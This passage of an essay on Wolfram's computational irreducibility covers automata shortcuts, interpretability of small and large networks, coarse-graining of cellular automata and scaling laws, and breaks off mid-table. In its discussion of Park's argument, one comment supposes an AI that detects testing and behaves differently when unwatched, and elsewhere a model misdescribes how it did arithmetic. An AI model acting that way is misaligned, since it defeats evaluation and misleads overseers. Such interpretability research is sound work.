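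Many automata have even shallower shortcuts, whose depth doesn't depend on T. Liu and colleagues derive these from the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which breaks automata down into simple counters and resettable memory units. The theorem gives no such shortcut for some automata, such as one that tracks the order of five objects as they are rearranged in any way. Liu and colleagues show that a constant-depth transformer of reasonable size could simulate these only if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

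A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will produce them, so Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to track 19 automata over 100 random symbols. A 16-layer network can't perform 100 steps in sequence, so it can succeed only by using a shortcut. It can't memorise the answers either, because it was trained on at most about a million of at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99 percent accurate on new sequences of the same kind, but training was unstable and many runs did worse.

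In one task, the automaton moved left and right along a line with a wall at each end. The theoretical shortcut for this task finds the most recent contact with a wall, and parts of the trained network's attention did the same. But Liu and colleagues could interpret only a few of their simplest models, and they don't claim that the other models used the methods from their proofs.

The learned shortcuts were also fragile. Accuracy on the lamp problem fell when 1s were more or less common than in training, and fell sharply on longer sequences. Liu and colleagues suspected that the network counts the 1s correctly and then uses a learned list of which totals are odd. Such a list would lack totals that were rare in training, and the network did make more mistakes on those. When Liu and colleagues trained a transformer to write out the intermediate states and pay most attention to recent tokens,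 it learned the step-by-step method and remained accurate on longer sequences.

This result is mixed for Wolfram's selection premise. Training produced a real mechanism, counting, without help. The list of odd totals is closer to one of the stones in Wolfram's analogy, a piece that fits where it was needed but has no reason to work elsewhere. The experiments provide less evidence about the irreducibility premise, because every finite automaton provably has a shortcut, so these tasks were never irreducible.

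### Networks trained to predict cellular automata

A cellular automaton with 64 cells also has a finite number of states, but 2⁶⁴ is far too many for the method of combining tables. Predicting it many steps ahead is therefore a better test of what training does when a task may have no useful shortcut. Wolfram's 59-layer network got the simple regions of a pattern right and the complicated ones only roughly right. But he tested one network on one automaton, so it is hard to tell how much of the error came from the difficulty of the rule and how much from the weaknesses of the network.

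In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on three elementary rules under the same conditions. Given only a random starting row of 64 cells, the networks had to predict the row after 48 steps. They quickly learned rule 15, under which each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour, so 48 steps move the whole row 48 places to the right. They made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, which produces moving structures that collide, they kept improving slowly throughout training.

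Finzi and colleagues use these rules to illustrate a measure they call epiplexity. Suppose someone sends data to a receiver with limited computing time by transmitting a program that predicts the data, followed by corrections to its predictions. Epiplexity is the length of the program in the shortest such message. Data from rule 15 has little epiplexity because a very short program is enough. Data from rule 30 also has little, because no program the receiver has time to run helps, so nearly the whole message consists of corrections. Data from rule 54 has much more, because lengthening the program continues to shorten the corrections by more than it adds. In practice, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the loss during training, for instance as the area between the loss curve and its final level.

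The number of steps matters as much as the rule. After 8 steps of rule 30, a cell depends on at most 17 cells of the starting row, while after 48 steps it can depend on the entire row. A transformer learned to predict the result of 8 steps as well as is theoretically possible, but did worse at recovering the starting row from the result.

Another experiment used 4 steps of rule 30 on 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells from the network. The network could still learn to make the best possible predictions, but the training it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. Finzi and colleagues point out that one would expect this if the network had learned to try every combination of hidden cells and discard those that contradicted the cells already revealed.

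Writing out intermediate steps can make a large difference, as the theorems suggest. On rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared a network that predicted the final row directly with one that produced the rows in between. The direct network did better with little computing power, but beyond a certain amount the step-by-step network suddenly overtook it, probably because it had learned to apply the rule repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues think the direct network had to rely on regularities among the moving structures, but they infer this from the measured epiplexity and didn't find those regularities inside the network.

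*Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024) reports that a transformer's accuracy fell to about 75 percent when it had to predict two or three steps ahead without intermediate states, and that giving it the rule hardly helped. Finzi and colleagues' success with 8 steps on a related task shows that transformers can do better, at least when the rule is always the same.

These experiments fit Wolfram's view that some processes resist prediction, although the failure of one kind of network with limited resources doesn't prove that a shortcut is impossible. They give less support to his account of how networks succeed. Training on 48 steps of rule 30 found nothing useful, not even an obscure computation that reproduced the answers. This wouldn't surprise Wolfram, who expects machine learning to use irreducible computations, not to reproduce a particular one on demand. Still,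 the contrast between the rules suggests that networks succeed where a task has regularities they can exploit. The experiments don't show whether people could follow how a network exploits them.

### A network that adds by rotation

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how trained networks get their answers. Its researchers can observe more of what they study than most other scientists can. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that anyone with access to a network can record every weight and every intermediate value. They see complexity as the real obstacle.

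The best-known success of mechanistic interpretability is a small transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. The training data contained only 30 percent of the possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and failed on the rest. After many more training steps, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

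Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles. For a modulus p, choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The network represents the inputs a and b by the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb. It then combines them using standard identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

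Finally, it gives each candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of full turns. If p is prime and k isn't a multiple of p, this happens exactly when a+b−c is a multiple of p, so the correct answer always gets the highest score.

A modulus of 7 is small enough to check by hand. Take a = 5 and b = 4. Their sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. For c = 2, a+b−c is 7, so the angle is k full turns and the score is 1 at every frequency. The scores of all seven candidates are:

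| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The table also shows why a network would use more than one frequency. With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. Different wrong answers score close to the right one at each frequency, so adding the scores widens the gap, which reaches 3.5 with all three frequencies. For a modulus of 113, the gap with a single frequency is much smaller, about 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five frequencies.

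Several tests supported this explanation. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies from the network's calculation ruined its performance, while removing everything else did no harm.

This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the selection premise. Training started from random weights and rewarded only correct answers, and nobody had built any trigonometry into the network. Yet training produced a mechanism that can be written in a few lines of algebra and that explains why the network is right about pairs outside its training data.

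Early in training, the network memorised its training pairs, which looks more like Wolfram's picture. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular mechanism grew gradually while the network still relied on memorisation, and that training later removed the memorised answers. The training included a penalty on large weights, which favours a compact mechanism over a long list of separate answers. Wolfram's later experiments similarly produced simpler solutions when he required them to be robust.

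Modular addition is also an unusually favourable case. Mathematicians have understood its perfect circular symmetry for centuries, and researchers chose it partly because it is simple. In Wolfram's terms, they looked where a large pocket of reducibility was already known to exist. Their success shows that training can build orderly mechanisms, but not how often it does so on tasks such as continuing a newspaper article.

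### A rival algorithm for the same task

Even on modular addition, different networks can use different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the method described above the "Clock" because it adds angles like hours on a clock face. They found that other networks use another method, which they call the "Pizza".

A Pizza network also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes their midpoint. All pairs with the same sum modulo p have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can work out the sum from that line. The name comes from the slices these lines cut the circle into.

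This method works poorly when the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet and are hard to tell apart. The Pizza's score for a candidate c is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which shrinks towards zero for such pairs. With a modulus of 7 and k = 1, this factor is 0.90 for the pair 5 and 4 but only 0.22 for the pair 5 and 1. At k = 2 the factor for 5 and 1 is 0.90, so a second frequency can make up for the weakness of the first.

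Zhong and colleagues could influence which method a network learned by changing its attention. Networks with standard attention tended to learn the Clock method, while those whose attention was fixed to treat all positions equally tended to learn the Pizza method. Some networks ran several methods side by side, and others used more complicated procedures.

Wolfram is therefore right that training can solve one problem in many ways, but people can understand the individual solutions in these cases. Because the solutions vary, an explanation that is correct for one network may be wrong for another that gives the same answers. Researchers can't tell which method a network uses from its accuracy alone.

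### Explanations that shorten a proof

Explanations of how a network works are hard to evaluate, because an appealing one may leave out what the network does on unusual inputs. For modular addition, researchers can check an explanation against all 12,769 input pairs, but checking every input isn't possible for most tasks.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test of understanding. Someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it works without trying every input, and a better explanation should allow a shorter proof.

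"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tests whether understanding how a network works can shorten a proof of its accuracy. It uses small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 17 million possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but takes a lot of computation. If the network works by attending most strongly to the largest number and copying it to the output, a proof can establish separately that larger numbers attract more attention and that the copying works, which takes far fewer calculations.

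Gross and colleagues used 102 proof strategies to guarantee a minimum accuracy for 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network's mechanism, and proofs based on more faithful explanations of the network guaranteed higher accuracy. But shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy than the network actually had.

They trace much of this loss to parts of the weights with no visible structure. These parts contribute many small errors that mostly cancel when the network runs. A short proof can't check each cancellation, so it has to allow for all of the errors pointing in the same direction, and these worst cases add up quickly.

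This makes the no-explanation premise testable. If a network had no useful high-level explanation, no proof of its accuracy could be much shorter than running it on every input. The small transformers do have much shorter proofs, because a clear mechanism accounts for most of what they do, but a residue with no known structure prevents those proofs from being exact. This residue may be the closest thing in these networks to what Wolfram describes, though a lack of structure doesn't imply irreducibility. A list of random numbers, for example, has no structure but can be read without a long computation.

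### How much of a large model researchers can explain

Large language models are much harder to analyze. Their internal units usually respond to many unrelated things, so looking at one unit at a time explains little. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which Lindsey and colleagues applied to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

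The method builds a substitute for parts of the model from millions of "features". Each feature is active only occasionally and often corresponds to something people can name, such as a particular city or a rhyme. For a given prompt, researchers draw a graph of how the active features influence each other and the output. They check the graph by suppressing or activating features in the original model and observing whether its output changes as expected.

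One of their examples is the sum 36 + 59. The graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the result, and the other works out exactly that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Together they produce 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. The real mechanism is less tidy than the modular addition network, but a person can follow it.

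Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure may overstate how much of the model's computation they understood, since even a successful graph, they write, captures only a small part of it. They also chose the prompts themselves, and most were short.

The other three quarters are difficult to interpret. On Wolfram's account, the successes would be pockets of reducibility in a computation that mostly has no explanation. But the method has known limitations that could hide an understandable mechanism. For example, it takes the model's attention pattern as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. The substitute features also fail to reproduce part of the original computation, which appears in the graph only as error.

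A single success rate can't show which of these possibilities is correct. If better tools kept raising the rate on prompts that researchers hadn't selected, the limits of the earlier tools would be the more likely explanation. If the rate stopped rising even though the tools reproduced the model's computation almost completely, Wolfram's account would become more plausible.

Simon and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to biology, which suggests that networks could be explained without a general theory. Biologists can explain how a heart pumps blood without deriving its structure from a short set of equations, even though many of its details are accidents of evolution. If large networks are similar, there could be much in them to explain, contrary to Wolfram's view, even if he is right that no compact theory describes their mechanisms.

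## Coarse-grained prediction of irreducible cellular automata

Irreducibility concerns the full state of a process, so it doesn't rule out simple descriptions that leave out most of the detail. An explanation of how a heart pumps blood, for example, leaves out nearly everything its molecules do. In 2004 Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether cellular automata that may be irreducible have such descriptions, and they extended this work in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

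### Running first or projecting first

Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description with one that keeps only some of its features. Israeli and Goldenfeld divide the row of an automaton into blocks of N cells and turn each block into a single coarse cell. A function they call the projection assigns a coarse value to each possible block. They then look for a rule that updates the coarse cells directly.

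The coarse rule has to pass a strict test. One person runs the original automaton for N steps and then projects the result. Another projects the starting row immediately and then runs the coarse rule for one step. Both must end up with the same coarse row:

P(fᴺ(a)) = g(P(a)) for every starting row a

Here fᴺ is N steps of the original rule, P is the projection and g is one step of the coarse rule. Running and projecting commute when P(fᴺ(x)) = g(P(x)) for every state x. The coarse state alone then determines the next coarse state, a property called closure. Predicting the coarse future therefore doesn't require the discarded detail, however far ahead the prediction goes.

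One coarse step covers N ordinary steps because an influence travels at most one cell per step. After N steps, a block of N cells can depend only on itself and its two neighbouring blocks, so the coarse rule, like the original rule, needs only three cells.

Rule 146 is the clearest example. It produces a black cell (1) only below 111, 100 or 001, and its patterns usually look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three and a projection that makes a block 1 only if all its cells are 1. Suppose three neighbouring blocks are 111, 111 and 110. These nine cells determine seven cells of the next row, then five, then the three cells of the middle block:

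```
           rule 146      projected
start      111111110     1 1 0
step 1      1111110
step 2       11110
step 3        110          0
```

Projecting first gives 1 1 0. The coarse rule is rule 128, which makes a cell black only if all three cells above it were black. This rule also turns 1 1 0 into 0, so projecting first or last gives the same result.

They agree for every starting row, because three black cells side by side can arise in only one way. If the first of the three came from 100, the second must have come from 001. The third would then have come from a triple beginning with 01, which always produces white. If the first came from 001, the second would be white for the same reason. So 111 must have come from 11111, and by the same reasoning, three steps earlier there were nine black cells in a row. A block is therefore solid black after three steps exactly when it and both its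 neighbours were solid black before.

Rule 128 is easy to predict without simulation because a coarse cell is black after t coarse steps only if all 2t + 1 coarse cells centred on it were black at the start. This shortcut matters more than the reduction in the number of cells, since grouping cells into fixed-size blocks reduces the work only by a constant factor.

A more natural projection can fail. Physicists often coarse-grain by taking averages or majorities, and a majority projection here makes a block 1 if at least two of its three cells are black. The rows 111 111 111 and 110 110 110 then both become 1 1 1. But three steps of rule 146 turn the middle block into 111 for the first row and 000 for the second. No coarse rule can produce both results from the same coarse row, so the majority projection isn't closed.

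### The search for projections

Intuition is a poor guide to which projections work, so Israeli and Goldenfeld searched systematically, starting with projections onto two colours. Excluding the two that give every block the same colour, there are 14 such projections for blocks of two cells, 254 for blocks of three and 65,534 for blocks of four. They tried all of these, but blocks of five would have required checking more than four billion.

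They also used a method that discards as little information as possible. It starts by treating two block patterns as the same. If this leads to conflicting results, it treats those results as the same too, and continues until no conflicts remain or only one coarse state is left. If a block size has any valid projection, trying every starting pair will find one. The resulting coarse automata often have many colours.

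The table shows some of the coarse descriptions.

| Original rule | Block size | Coarse rule | What the coarse cell records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2 | 90 | whether the two cells differ |
| 105 | 2 | 150 | whether the two cells match |
| 146 | 3 | 128 | whether the block is solid black |
| 184 | 2 | a three-colour rule | how many of the two cells are black |
| 110 | 5 | 0 | whether the block is 01010 |

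Rule 184 is a simple model of single-lane traffic. Black cells are cars, and a car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. The coarse automaton loses the exact positions of the cars but still shows traffic jams, stretches of empty road and freely moving traffic. The projection keeps roughly what a traffic planner would want to know, but rule 184 is not one of the complicated rules.

### Irrelevant and relevant detail

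A coarse description can leave out detail that makes no difference to the original automaton's later behaviour. Israeli and Goldenfeld call such detail irrelevant. In rule 146, they found two pairs of six-cell blocks for which replacing one member of the pair with the other changes the next few rows, but the difference soon disappears. Merging each pair reduces the 64 possible blocks to 62 coarse states, and the resulting automaton is as complex as the original.

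The projection from rule 146 to rule 128 also discards detail that can affect the original pattern forever. For example, an all-white row and a row with a single black cell both look entirely white after projection. Under rule 146, the black cell grows into the same nested triangle as under rule 90, because the two rules differ only where black cells are adjacent in a row, which never happens in this triangle. The triangle widens forever, but the coarse row stays white because the triangle never contains three black cells in a row.

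A complicated automaton can have a simple coarse description only if the projection discards differences that affect the detailed pattern but never the coarse one. The coarse description is therefore useless to anyone who cares about those differences.

### How far the results go

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. They couldn't find any for the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of these with left and right reversed, black and white swapped, or both. Rules 30, 45 and 106 produce random-looking patterns, but rule 154 is one of the simpler rules, so the failures aren't limited to rules that look complex. In their 2006 paper, they suspected that limited computing power was the cause.

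Their result for rule 110, the only elementary rule they considered proven to be irreducible, predicts very little. They reduced it to rule 0, under which every cell turns white after one step. This works because rule 110 can never produce the pattern 01010, which can therefore appear only in the starting row. If 01010 becomes 1 and every other block of five cells becomes 0, the coarse row is white from the first coarse step onwards. The prediction is exact and holds forever, but it covers only the absence of 01010 after the starting row. The random-looking rules 18 and 126 and the more structured rule 54 also reduce to rule 0.

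Other coarse versions of rule 110 keep more information but are not simple. With blocks of 12 cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld eliminated 1,131 of the 4,096 possible block states as irrelevant. They also noted that once patterns that can't recur have disappeared, a much smaller table is enough to update the blocks, about 3 percent of the full size for blocks of 21 cells. Each block size saves only a constant amount of work, so these savings don't make rule 110 reducible.

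Israeli and Goldenfeld found a less trivial case among automata with more colours. Albert and Culik had designed a universal automaton with 14 colours but left some entries in its rule table open. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these entries with a rule that copies the cell's current colour. They then grouped the cells in pairs and obtained a four-colour automaton in which every cell keeps its colour forever. This automaton shows only the locations of three kinds of lasting structure. The result is better evidence that a universal automaton can have a predictable feature of some interest, though other ways of filling the table might not have allowed it.

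Such a case is also easy to build. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an automaton in which each cell contains a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The whole system is as hard to predict as rule 110, but ignoring the letters leaves a predictable automaton, because the digits evolve independently of them. A predictable feature may therefore reveal nothing about the process that makes the whole system hard to predict.

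### The argument for large-scale simplicity

Israeli and Goldenfeld found many coarse descriptions and asked why they were so common. Only about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour automata can be projected onto two colours. But when they grouped the cells of elementary automata in pairs, which also gives four colours, about a third of the resulting automata could be projected onto two.

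Israeli and Goldenfeld's explanation is that the rule for blocks is highly structured. For blocks of three cells, a complete table lists the outcome for each of 512 combinations of three neighbouring blocks and takes 1,536 bits. But an elementary rule has only 8 bits of information, and a short program can generate the whole table from them. The table becomes more compressible as the blocks get larger. They conjectured that this regularity makes valid projections increasingly likely, until almost every cellular automaton has one at a large enough scale.

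They couldn't prove this, so they tested it numerically. They generated random rule tables with limited information, usually 10,000 for each setting, and found that the share with a valid projection approached 100 percent as the information decreased. The same happened when they required the two coarse colours to stand for equal numbers of original states, which excluded projections that single out one pattern that never occurs.

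The experiment supports the conjecture, but it tested artificially generated tables, and most of the actual block tables were too large to search. The measure of information (Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object) also ignores how long the program takes to run, which is what irreducibility is about. The block tables of rule 30 have just as short a description as those of rule 146, so a short description doesn't guarantee a predictable pattern.

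In a more direct test, they looked only for patterns that can't recur, like 01010 in rule 110. They found that almost all automata have such patterns if the blocks are large enough, but rule 30 has none at any block size. Under rule 30, changing the left cell always changes the outcome, whatever the other two cells are. Given any desired row, one can therefore choose two neighbouring cells of the row above freely and work out the others from right to left. Every pattern has a possible predecessor, so none becomes impossible.

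The other 15 unsuccessful rules also have this property, on either the left or the right side, so they can't be trivially reduced to rule 0 at any scale. The property doesn't rule out every coarse description, since rule 90 also has it and can still be coarse-grained.

### Mixed arrays

The projection from rule 146 to rule 128 depends on every cell following rule 146. Wolfram's first rule array uses both rule 146 and rule 4, and training can assign either rule to any position, so the projection does not show that his trained arrays have simple coarse descriptions.

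Suppose the first two steps use rule 4 everywhere. A single black cell in the middle of a white row stays where it is. If the third step uses rule 4 directly below the cell and rule 146 on either side, the result is the block 111. An all-white row stays white under the same rules. Both starting rows project to 0 0 0, but after three steps the middle block projects to 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The projection that works for rule 146 is therefore not closed in this array.

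A particular array might still have some other coarse description, but researchers would have to look for it separately. The same applies to a neural network, whose weights differ from layer to layer. The results for uniform automata show that a system with complicated detail can also have a simple coarse description, but they can't show how often training produces such systems.

### Prediction as a matter of degree

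Wolfram's no-explanation premise holds that an irreducible computation has no general high-level explanation worth having. Some philosophers take a similar step when they define emergent phenomena as those that can be predicted only by simulation, and appeal to irreducibility to guarantee this. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) objects in *Setting the Demons Loose* that irreducibility rules out prediction only by impossibly high standards, which require it to work for every case, over unlimited time or with unlimited precision.

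The standard depends on how one interprets irreducibility. One interpretation uses Turing's result on the halting problem, which is that no single method can tell for every program and input whether the program will ever stop. Many different methods can still each work for a large group of cases. Another equates irreducibility with the kind of difficulty in the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of towns. Finding the exact answer can take impractically long, but people often find good approximate routes quickly.

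Tabatabaei Ghomi also points out that scientists grade predictions. For example, weather forecasters use the Brier score. For each day, they subtract 1 from the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred and 0 from the probability they gave to each of the others, then add up the squares of these differences. The score is the average of these sums over all days. Perfect forecasts score 0, and completely confident but wrong ones score 2.

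Suppose it rains on ten days in a row, and two forecasters each expect rain on six of them and sun on the other four. The one who is always 60 percent confident scores 0.48, and the one who is always 90 percent confident scores 0.66, where lower is better. Giving rain and sun equal chances every day would score 0.50, which is slightly worse than the cautious forecaster but better than the overconfident one.

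So whether irreducibility supports the no-explanation premise depends on what counts as an explanation. Irreducibility may rule out explanations that let people work out every detail of a network's behaviour without running it, but hardly any science offers explanations of that kind. Irreducibility alone doesn't rule out explanations that only have to predict some important features reasonably well.

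A coarse-grained view does not always remove an automaton's irreducibility, although Tabatabaei Ghomi claims that it does. Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom he cites, found no coarse description for 16 rules, and their 63-colour version of rule 110 is as complex as the original. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always help either. For a single distant cell in the centre column of rule 30, the obvious forecast gives black and white equal chances and scores 0.50. Wolfram found no regularity in his statistical tests that would improve on it, and no one knows of a useful approximation that beats this forecast without doing the full computation.

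Sornette (2025) makes a similar overstatement in *Mastering Uncertainty*. A gas obeys a simple law even though its molecules move in complicated ways, and he concludes from this that irreducibility reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables. This may be true when people are asking about the wrong variables, but better variables wouldn't give anyone a faster way to compute the full state of rule 110.

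An irreducible process may therefore have a useful high-level description or lack one. The no-explanation premise doesn't follow from irreducibility alone, though it could still be true of a particular network.

### The dispute over interpretability

Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, used irreducibility to argue against relying on mechanistic interpretability for AI safety. Park expected a very capable AI system interacting with its environment to be irreducible, as ecosystems and brains seem to be. If so, the most efficient way to predict its behaviour in a given environment would be to run it there. Studying its internal circuits might eventually lead to understanding, but too slowly to be a reliable safety plan.

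Park argues that coarse-grained models, such as those of game theory, can still make robust predictions about such systems, though only for a limited range of questions. Park's example from biology is Fisher's principle, which explains why most sexually reproducing species have about equal numbers of male and female offspring. It makes a precise prediction without tracing the effects of individual genes. Park considers such precision extremely rare, however, and notes that coarse models in biology and economics usually predict only the direction of a change or the general shape of a relationship.

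Park's main historical evidence is the failure of the Human Brain Project, an expensive attempt to simulate the brain in detail. Park attributes this failure to irreducibility. The critics quoted in the post objected instead that the project had sidelined researchers who study thought and behaviour, and the neuroscientist Peter Dayan called its main goal "radically premature". A project can fail because scientists don't yet know enough, even if its goal is possible in principle.

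One commenter replied that people can use detailed knowledge of a network's mechanism to make coarse predictions. Someone who understands roughly how AlphaZero, a chess-playing AI, works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its exact moves without running it. Interpretability might similarly reveal that a system checks whether it is being tested and behaves differently if it isn't, even if researchers can't predict everything the system will do. Park agreed that coarse-grained information was more promising, but remained somewhat pessimistic about it.

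Another commenter objected that the concept of irreducibility treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no property. Ecologists and chemists both use coarse-grained models, but chemists can usually predict much more in unfamiliar conditions. Calling a neural network irreducible doesn't tell us whether it is more like an ecosystem or a chemical reaction. I&G's results support this objection, since the same universal automaton can have one coarse description that is nearly empty and another that follows its lasting structures.

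Park's claim about speed is harder to dismiss than the appeal to irreducibility, because understanding may come too late to be useful even when it is possible. Circuit tracing has partly succeeded on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is more than a strict reading of Park's argument would lead us to expect, but it is far from explaining everything a model might do in a new environment.

### Predictable features that nobody needs

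Wolfram can accept all these coarse descriptions as pockets of reducibility and still doubt that such pockets concern anything people want to know. The automata give him some support, since mapping every block to 0 gives any automaton a perfectly closed projection that contains no information. Israeli and Goldenfeld exclude this projection, but their reduction of rule 110 to rule 0 is only slightly more informative.

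Even the reduction of rule 146 has this weakness. In a random starting row, one block in 8 is solid black. The proportion falls to one in 512 after one coarse step, because nine neighbouring cells must all have started black, and to one in 32,768 after two. The coarse row soon becomes almost entirely white while the original automaton continues to produce a complicated pattern, so the prediction is correct but leaves out nearly everything interesting about rule 146.

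Israeli and Goldenfeld also note that the system determines which projections are valid, and observers can only choose among those. The number of cars on a stretch of road is a valid projection for rule 184, but the majority colour isn't one for rule 146. Similarly, developers may care whether a network is honest or can do a certain task, but that doesn't make these features predictable from other coarse facts about the network.

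### Closure in a neural network

A useful coarse description of a neural network must keep something people care about and be closed, at least statistically. Statistical closure is weaker than the exact condition for automata, because the coarse state only has to determine the probability of each later coarse state. Knowing the discarded detail should hardly improve the forecast. A gas meets this standard because nearly all arrangements of its molecules with the same temperature, pressure and volume behave alike on a large scale, even though a few would not. Israeli and Goldenfeld required exact agreement partly because there is no natural way to make the errors gradually smaller in automata.

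One can apply this test to a network's computation as it passes from layer to layer. The modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied still worked when they kept only its five frequencies, direct evidence that it didn't need the discarded detail. The angles at these frequencies also determine the answer, so the description keeps the information needed for the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, a description based on the substitute features alone isn't closed if the part of the computation they miss affects the answer.

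The test also applies to training, where the detailed state includes all the weights and the coarse state might be the loss. Researchers could take networks with different weights but the same loss, continue training them in the same way, and see whether their losses stay close together. If they don't, the coarse state must include more than the loss, such as the learning rate (which scales each change to the weights) or the amount of training so far. Researchers can make this comparison by repeating training runs with different seeds.

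Predicting the loss of a large, untrained network from the losses of small trained ones also requires loss to vary regularly with size. The commuting condition doesn't guarantee this, because it concerns the future of a single system. Even if every network's loss followed a predictable course, that course could change unpredictably with size. Engineers have to establish the regularity by measurement.

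## Scaling laws as measured regularities and as forecasts

To measure how loss depends on size, researchers train a series of small models the same way and record the final loss of each. They plot these losses against the number of weights, the amount of training text or the computation used, and fit a curve to the points. Then they extend the curve to sizes nobody has trained yet. They call the fitted formula a scaling law. It is usually a power law, in which doubling the size always lowers the loss, or one part of it, by the same percentage.

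### Two answers from similar experiments

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights (usually called parameters in this field) on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When only one resource was in short supply, a simple formula described the loss:

```
L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076    N = number of parameters
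L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095    D = number of training tokens
L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸  / C)^0.050    C = training compute
```

Compute here is in petaflop-days, each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Losses are in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm instead of base 2, so one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The network's shape made little difference to the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, although the two can hardly be carrying out the same steps.

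The formulas also implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers of large models roughly followed this advice for the next two years. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on only 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that the large language models of the time were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one experiment, they fixed nine computing budgets and used each to train models of several sizes. For each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones used up the budget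 before they had been trained on enough text. As the budget grew, the best model size and the amount of training text grew at about the same rate. Two other methods gave similar results, and the usual rule of thumb drawn from this work is 20 tokens per parameter.

The disagreement came partly from the learning rate, which engineers usually lower on a fixed schedule during training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and measured some losses partway through, while the learning rate was still high. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss. Most of their models were also very small, and Hoffmann and colleagues found a slight curve in the trend, so a line fitted to small models has a different slope from one fitted to larger models.

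Both teams had smooth curves that fitted their own data, but following the earlier curve wasted compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the later rule gave the same benefit as increasing compute 1.75 times for models of GPT-2's scale, and 4 times for models of the scale of Google's PaLM.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-token rule gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model for much longer, because it is cheaper to run.

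### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a single formula to the final losses of their runs:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

The constant E is the loss floor, which no amount of scale removes. It should correspond to the unpredictability of text itself, since even a perfect predictor can't be sure which word a person will write next. Researchers often call it "irreducible loss", but it is unrelated to computational irreducibility. The other two terms are the extra loss from the model's limited size and from the limited amount of training text.

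To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. The table shows how the loss changes with model size and the amount of text.

| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
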